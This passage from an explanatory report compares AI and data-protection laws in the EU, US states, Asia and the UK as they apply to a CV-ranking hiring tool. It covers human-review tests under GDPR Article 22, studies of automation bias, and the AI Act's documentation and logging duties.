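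That defence depends on how good the oversight is, and for hiring tools the vendor does the first check itself. Among Annex III systems, only some biometric ones currently need assessment by an outside body. Still, a law on product sales has to determine whether a company may sell a product before years of evidence are available. The objection is therefore stronger against the EU's use of the word "trustworthy" than against its decision to set a threshold.

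### What already applies in the EU

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
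| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most disclosure duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
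| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities responsible for enforcement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) concludes that the amendment gives companies more time but does not materially reduce their work. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also cautions against treating it as a general pause.

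The amendment permanently relaxed some rules. Companies now need only take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. A component that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. The amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

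The amendment makes discrimination easier to find in one respect. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception now extends to deployers, so an employer could check whether the ranking tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. The employer must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards, but the exception does not require it to run the check.

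Older systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If a vendor lawfully puts its ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Employers using the tool are exempt too. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns, including ones that would make the tool fairer. Vendors that update their software often will find the exemption harder to keep. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

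EU data protection and discrimination law already covers the ranking tool, whatever its status under the AI Act, so applicants have some protection in the meantime.

### Who enforces the AI Act?

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are lawful, supervise most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also made the office the only supervisor of many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The office is also the only supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

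This splits the supervision of hiring tools between national authorities and the AI Office. A national authority supervises a vendor that builds its tool on another company's model. The AI Office supervises a large AI company that sells a ranking tool built on its own model, while national authorities still supervise the employers that use the tool. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it cooperates.

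The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk rules, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving a regulator misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. A small vendor with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. The amendment extended the use of the lower figure to somewhat larger companies for everything except banned practices.

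### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but the law never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments.

Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) reports that businesses objected to the breadth of the risk-management and impact-assessment duties. Legislators had tried to revise the law ever since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The AI company xAI then challenged it in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April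 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect. The law also faced pressure from the state's attorney general, who had said he would not enforce it that summer, and from President Trump, who had issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the 2024 law from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the special duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. Companies must instead give notices, keep records, and let people correct their data and request a human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law.

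Colorado's law defines its scope by the type of decision rather than by a list of systems. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision in any of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example through ranking. The CV tool is therefore covered, but software that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, without scoring or recommending anyone, is not.

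Colorado's law applies to developers and deployers doing business in the state, with no general exemption for small firms. Developers include companies that knowingly supply a component for a covered system. The law has exemptions for insurers and health-care organisations that already follow certain other rules, but these don't apply when they are hiring.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The state's consumer protection law sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. With that budget, the department is unlikely to look for many violations that nobody has reported.

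### California's privacy rules

California reached a similar result through privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote regulations on automated decisions under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover decisions on lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so whether a system is covered depends on what the human reviewer does.

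The duties fall mainly on the business that uses the software, and only if the Consumer Privacy Act covers that business. The Act covers businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A restaurant with 20 employees would normally be too small for the California rules, but Colorado's law would cover it if it used the same ranking tool there.

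The laws also differ on self-employed workers. Suppose a delivery platform uses software to choose which couriers to engage as independent contractors. California's regulations mention independent contracting, and Annex III covers access to self-employment. Colorado's employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it doesn't cover the couriers.

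The agency and California's attorney general can both enforce the rules. The maximum penalty is $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional. If an employer failed to notify the 900 unread applicants and each failure counted separately, the maximum total would be about $2.4 million in California for unintentional violations, and $18 million in Colorado.

California's employment discrimination law also covers hiring software and other automated systems, as the state's civil rights regulations have made clear since October 2025. The law applies to many businesses too small to fall under the privacy rules.

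### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it places special duties on "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including energy, health care, transport, education, public services, hiring and loan screening. It also requires companies to label the output of generative AI, and sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's list of bans.

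Its duties apply to "AI business operators", which are companies that develop AI or use it to offer products and services to others. The vendor of the ranking tool qualifies. An employer that only ranks its own applicants appears to be a "user", someone who receives an AI product or service, and the main duties do not apply to users. This is a large gap compared with the EU, because the employer chose to read only 100 CVs.

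The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act, which also covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large vendor would probably worry more about bad publicity or an order to stop its conduct.

Japan's AI promotion law has applied in full since September 2025. It sets up a government headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, and calls on businesses to cooperate. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give guidance or advice. The law has no list of high-risk systems and no fines. In Bovens's terms, the government is a forum that can ask questions but cannot impose formal sanctions under this law. Japan's privacy and employment laws still apply.

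China regulates particular technologies and services. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and those on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. The generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a company that uses a language model only internally. They are partly intended to control content, and require providers to prevent output that threatens state power or "core socialist values".

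The Chinese law most relevant to the ranking tool is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, whatever technology a company uses. The employer is therefore covered if it decides how to use applicants' data, even when the generative AI rules do not apply. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement of the data law and the AI rules.

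### The United Kingdom and the Council of Europe convention

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In 2023 its government set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to challenge decisions. The principles create no duties for companies, but an employer using the ranking tool must comply with data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, under which a rejected applicant can take a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal. The data protection regulator can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

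This approach avoids arguments about what counts as AI, because a discriminatory ranking is unlawful whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced it. But no regulator is responsible for checking hiring tools before employers buy them. Canada also proposed a general statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up an international treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments to ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds states and the EU, not companies directly. Governments must apply it to public bodies and to private firms acting for them. For other firms, such as the employer in the hiring example, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations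 or address the risks by other measures. The treaty exempts national security activities.

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after it opened, no signatory had done so.

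### The laws side by side

The maximum penalties below are those most relevant to AI systems, and other laws may add to them.

| Law | Covered systems | Who has duties | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned, high-risk and disclosure-only systems; general-purpose models | Mainly providers and deployers | National authorities; AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover; for high-risk duties, €15 million or 3% | In stages from February 2025; hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
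| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences decisions in seven areas | Developers and deployers | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in five areas | Businesses above set thresholds | California Privacy Protection Agency; attorney general | $7,988 per intentional violation | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |
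| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, generative AI and very large models | Companies that develop AI or offer it to others | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 22 January 2026; fines at least a year later |
| Japan's AI promotion law | AI in general | Government; businesses should cooperate | Central government | None | September 2025 |
| China's data and AI rules | Automated decisions using personal data; public algorithmic and generative AI services | Organisations handling the data; service providers | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under the data law | In stages from November 2021 |
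| United Kingdom | No AI-specific category; data protection and equality law apply | Organisations using personal data; employers | Data protection regulator; tribunals hear discrimination claims | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law | Already in force |
| Council of Europe convention | AI activities that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Governments that ratify it | Each government's own oversight bodies | None set by the treaty | About three months after the fifth qualifying ratification |

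## Does a human reviewer take a decision outside the rules?

Some laws apply only when software makes a decision without real human involvement, so an employer may be able to avoid them by having a recruiter review the software's output. EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy regulations allow this only if the review is genuine. In the hiring example, the recruiter reads 100 CVs, so the 900 applicants below the cut-off get no human review. Colorado's law and the AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

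### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it protects people even if they never object. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

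An organisation may still make such a decision in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, face tighter limits. The maximum fine for breaking Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

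Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a recruiter routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated, so an employer can't escape the ban just by having a recruiter click "reject" for each applicant.

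The employer in the hiring example therefore needs one of the three exceptions for the 900 applicants. Consent is a weak basis, because an applicant who fears losing her chance of the job cannot freely refuse. The contract exception is more promising, because the authorities accept in the same guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. The argument is harder to make with 1,000 applications, since a recruiter spending two minutes on each CV could read the other 900 in 30 hours.

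### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that the lenders who buy its credit scores make the decisions (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

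The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court of Justice was also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to account for its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

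The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the rules to apply. A bank that refuses 95% of low scorers clearly draws strongly on it, but one that refuses 60% after reading each file is a harder case. The employer in the hiring example is similar to the first bank, since nobody ranked below 100th gets an interview.

The ranking tool's vendor has its own duties under Article 22 only if it is a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning that it decides for itself how to use people's data. SCHUFA is a controller because it does this. A vendor that processes CVs only on an employer's instructions is not a controller, and the employer remains responsible for the decision. A vendor that keeps its own database of candidates and sells scores to many employers would look much more like SCHUFA.

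### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, at the time the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

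The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the software could close the account permanently. Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips the driver did not intend to complete (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority concluded that Uber had broken Article 22 and had also told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

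Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The last point contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it leaves out the fraud suspensions. The fine is large partly because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover.

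Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Even if the fine stands, it will not settle how much human review is enough, because the deactivations that the Dutch authority penalised involved a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a less clear-cut case in April 2023, when drivers sued Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber's staff had taken some part in those decisions, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic and applied Article 22.

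### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B still bans solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, with narrow exceptions.

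For other significant decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions and may let software decide if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement.

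A British employer may therefore let the tool reject 900 people without anyone reading their CVs, provided the employer tells them and gives them a way to challenge the result. The stricter rule in Article 22B applies if the tool takes account of an applicant's disability or trade union membership, both of which can easily appear in a CV.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted the new test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand how the system works and where it fails, look at the data behind the output, and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must do this for every person before the decision takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. Helping to design the tool doesn't count either, because that happens long before anyone applies.

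The ICO does not treat software as making a decision when it only applies a fixed rule that a person set. One example is software that automatically rejects every job applicant who answers "no" when asked whether they have the right to work in the UK. The cut-off at 100 is also a fixed rule, but the ranking tool's evaluation of applicants determines who falls below it, so the employer probably can't use this exclusion.

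A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* closely resembles the hiring example. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions. The 900 applicants in the hiring example get even less attention, because nobody looks at their CVs.

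The ICO published this guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The code was still in preparation in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The draft shows how the regulator is likely to interpret the law, but the courts may interpret it differently.

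### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations will treat software as substantially replacing a human decision-maker if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. They set a three-part test for that involvement. The person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
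- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who understands the ranking and is free to ignore it still fails the test if she looks at nothing else. She passes for the 100 applicants whose CVs she properly reads, but not for the 900 whose CVs she never opens. An employer covered by the regulations must therefore tell those 900 applicants that it uses the tool. California normally also lets people opt out of such software, but an employer need not offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

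Colorado's new law applies if the software "materially influences" the decision. Even if a recruiter reads all 1,000 CVs, the law still applies if the software's ranking affected whom she chose. A rejected applicant can then ask for human review.

Each approach has a drawback. California's rules encourage employers to review applications properly, because doing so exempts them, but also to exaggerate how much they review. A regulator would have to find out what a recruiter looked at, perhaps months earlier. In Colorado, the attorney general only has to show that the ranking made a difference, but an employer whose recruiters read every CV carefully has the same basic duties as one whose recruiters don't.

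### The AI Act's oversight duty

Under the AI Act, human review does not take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category. Article 14 instead makes human oversight one of the requirements the tool must meet, from 2 December 2027. The vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

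- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the tool safely.

Under Article 26 the employer must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

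Article 14 does not require anyone to check every result. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not cover hiring tools. A personnel manager who monitors the ranking tool, compares results for men and women each month and can switch it off might satisfy Article 14 without reading any of the 900 CVs. The employer would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

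| Rule | Can human review take a decision outside the rule? | The 900 unread applicants | The 100 applicants whose CVs the recruiter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if the reviewer has real influence | Covered; the employer needs one of three exceptions | Not covered if the review is genuine |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if involvement is meaningful for each person | Covered; the employer must provide safeguards | Not covered if the review is genuine |
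| California's regulations | Yes, if the review passes the three-part test | Covered if the business is large enough | Not covered if the review passes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not while the output materially influences the decision | Covered | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome |
| AI Act | No | Covered from December 2027 | Covered from December 2027 |

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

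All these tests assume that a competent person with the power to overrule software will do so when it is wrong, but experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, though the researchers told them the gauges were more reliable. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

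Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly.

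In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the study closest to the hiring example, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates with no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They were not choosing real colleagues, and professional recruiters might be more careful, but the result is worrying for any law that treats a human reviewer as protection against discrimination.

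Better software may make reviewers less attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. An employer could therefore buy a more accurate ranking tool and end up with less effective oversight.

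Article 14's emphasis on awareness looks weak in light of this evidence. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Changing the order of work is more promising. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making 199 people think before relying on an AI, such as having them decide for themselves before they saw its suggestion. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. A recruiter could likewise assess each CV before seeing its rank, but the employer would then lose most of the time the tool was meant to save.

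Overruling software does not always improve decisions either, and a reviewer with real discretion can make them worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with people who left sooner. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and this result does not show whether the test was fair.

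### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they used automated tools in hiring. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most of the employers believed that their tools merely supported human decisions. They said they required managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers.

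Because the employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too vague to tell candidates properly how the employer was using their data.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants. The findings therefore can't show how common the problem is across the economy, or whether the tools rejected good candidates. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case the problem is worse than the findings suggest. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about jobseekers. Those organisations have committed to acting on its recommendations,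 according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also loosen the contract exception, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The employer could then rely on the exception without showing that reading 1,000 CVs was impractical, although applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

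The case for the change is mainly legal certainty, as explained in a recital of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft marked up with changes to the Commission's proposal. Organisations would know that the mere possibility of human review does not rule out automation, and they would have to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The experiments on automation bias also lend the proposal some support. If many reviewers only rubber-stamp the output, it may be more honest to permit automation openly and give people a real chance to challenge it than to encourage employers to stage a review.

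Opponents think it would remove an important protection. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's package would weaken workers' data rights. A right to challenge a decision helps only people who know about it and have the time to use it. In the hiring example, most of the 900 applicants will probably move on to the next vacancy.

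The change may not be adopted. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* found that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have removed it from an early compromise text. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. EDRi's assessment covers only the earlier draft. In mid-November the GDPR amendments were still only proposals, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

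## What must be documented, and who gets to see it?

An employer that claims its recruiters review every CV may have to prove it, as may a vendor that claims its hiring tool treats men and women alike. Under the AI Act, the vendor must write most of the records that could be used to test such claims, and regulators can read all of them. The employer gets instructions and some logs, the public can see a database entry, and a rejected applicant has no right under the Act to see the vendor's file. These rules apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Similar duties already apply to general-purpose models, and Colorado and California have their own record-keeping rules.

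### The vendor's technical file

Documentation starts with risk management under Article 9. The vendor must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat this throughout the tool's life. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. For example, the vendor might decide that a one-year career break may lower an applicant's ranking by at most 15 places. If tests show a drop of 40 places and the vendor then raises the limit to 50, the change should be visible in its records.

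Article 10 requires the vendor to document where its training CVs came from, why they were originally collected, how its staff labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps remain. The vendor must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. If it treated "promoted within three years" as the mark of a good candidate, it should say so, because that assumption could introduce a bias against mothers.

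All this goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires before the tool goes on sale. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including:

- the tool's purpose and what it is designed to optimise;
- the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the training data and the system's architecture;
- accuracy for the groups of people on whom employers will use the tool;
- test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
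- later changes, and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

The signed test reports may matter most in a dispute, because they show what the vendor knew and when.

Small and medium-sized vendors may use a simplified form for the file, which the Commission must draw up. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this option to somewhat larger companies. How much this weakens the file depends on how much detail the form requires. The Commission must also publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, which leaves vendors of hiring tools three months to use it.

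A regulator can demand the whole file and the training data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents they need for their work. Under the amendment, these bodies must ask the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the vendor or employer if necessary. Equality bodies still keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

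### Logs

The technical file describes the tool in general, so a dispute about one applicant depends on the logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and who verified the match, only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, so the vendor of a ranking tool must decide how much detail makes the tool traceable.

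Many companies log too little to reconstruct a decision. Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business software often records an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the settings or any later processing. Suppose a hiring tool ranks an applicant 640th in May, the vendor updates the tool in June, and the applicant complains in September. The employer may have her CV and her rank but no way to tell which version of the tool produced the rank.

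Even a complete technical log may not show what the recruiter did. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not capture. A log might show that the recruiter opened a CV at 10.02 and rejected it at 10.03, but not whether she considered anything except the rank, which a data protection regulator needs to know to decide whether her review was genuine.

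The short retention period for logs is another weakness. The vendor must keep the technical file for ten years after the tool goes on sale, but the vendor and the employer need to keep the logs they control for only six months, according to a guide to the Act by the software company Flux Point Studios. Other laws can require a longer or shorter period. In France, a job applicant has five years from discovering discrimination to sue for compensation. By the time she sues, the employer may have lawfully deleted the record of her ranking. Data protection law gives it a reason to do so, because companies must not keep personal data longer than necessary.

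### Instructions, the public database and incident reports

The employer's main document is the set of instructions that the vendor must supply under Article 13. The vendor must state the tool's purpose, accuracy and limitations, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, how to oversee it and store its logs, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 26 requires the employer to follow these instructions. If the vendor advises recruiters to read at least the top 300 CVs because the ranking is too imprecise for short shortlists, an employer that reads only 100 breaks Article 26.

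The public can read these instructions too. Under Article 49, the vendor must register the tool in an EU database before selling it. The entry for a hiring tool includes the instructions, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is on sale. A trade union could check whether an employer follows the instructions, if it knew that the employer used the tool. The database doesn't show which private employers use it, because only public bodies have to register as deployers.

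The public learns less about tools that vendors consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Vendors originally had to include a short summary of their reasons and a list of the countries where the tool was available in each entry, but the 2026 amendment removed both requirements. The entry still shows which exemption the vendor relies on, but only a regulator can ask for the reasoning.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a ranking tool can therefore qualify. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within two days if the breach is widespread across several countries. An employer that discovers the problem must tell the provider and the authorities immediately. Reports go to the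 national regulator, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises.

The Act does not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders will still depend largely on incidents that become public in other ways. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. Such counts probably miss most biased rankings, because a rejected applicant sees only her own result and the employer does not have to compare results across groups unless the vendor's instructions call for it.

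### General-purpose models and the code of practice

If the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, that company holds some of the evidence. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request details of the model's design, training, testing and energy use. The other is for companies that build on the model and describes what it can and cannot do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both unless the model has systemic risk. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

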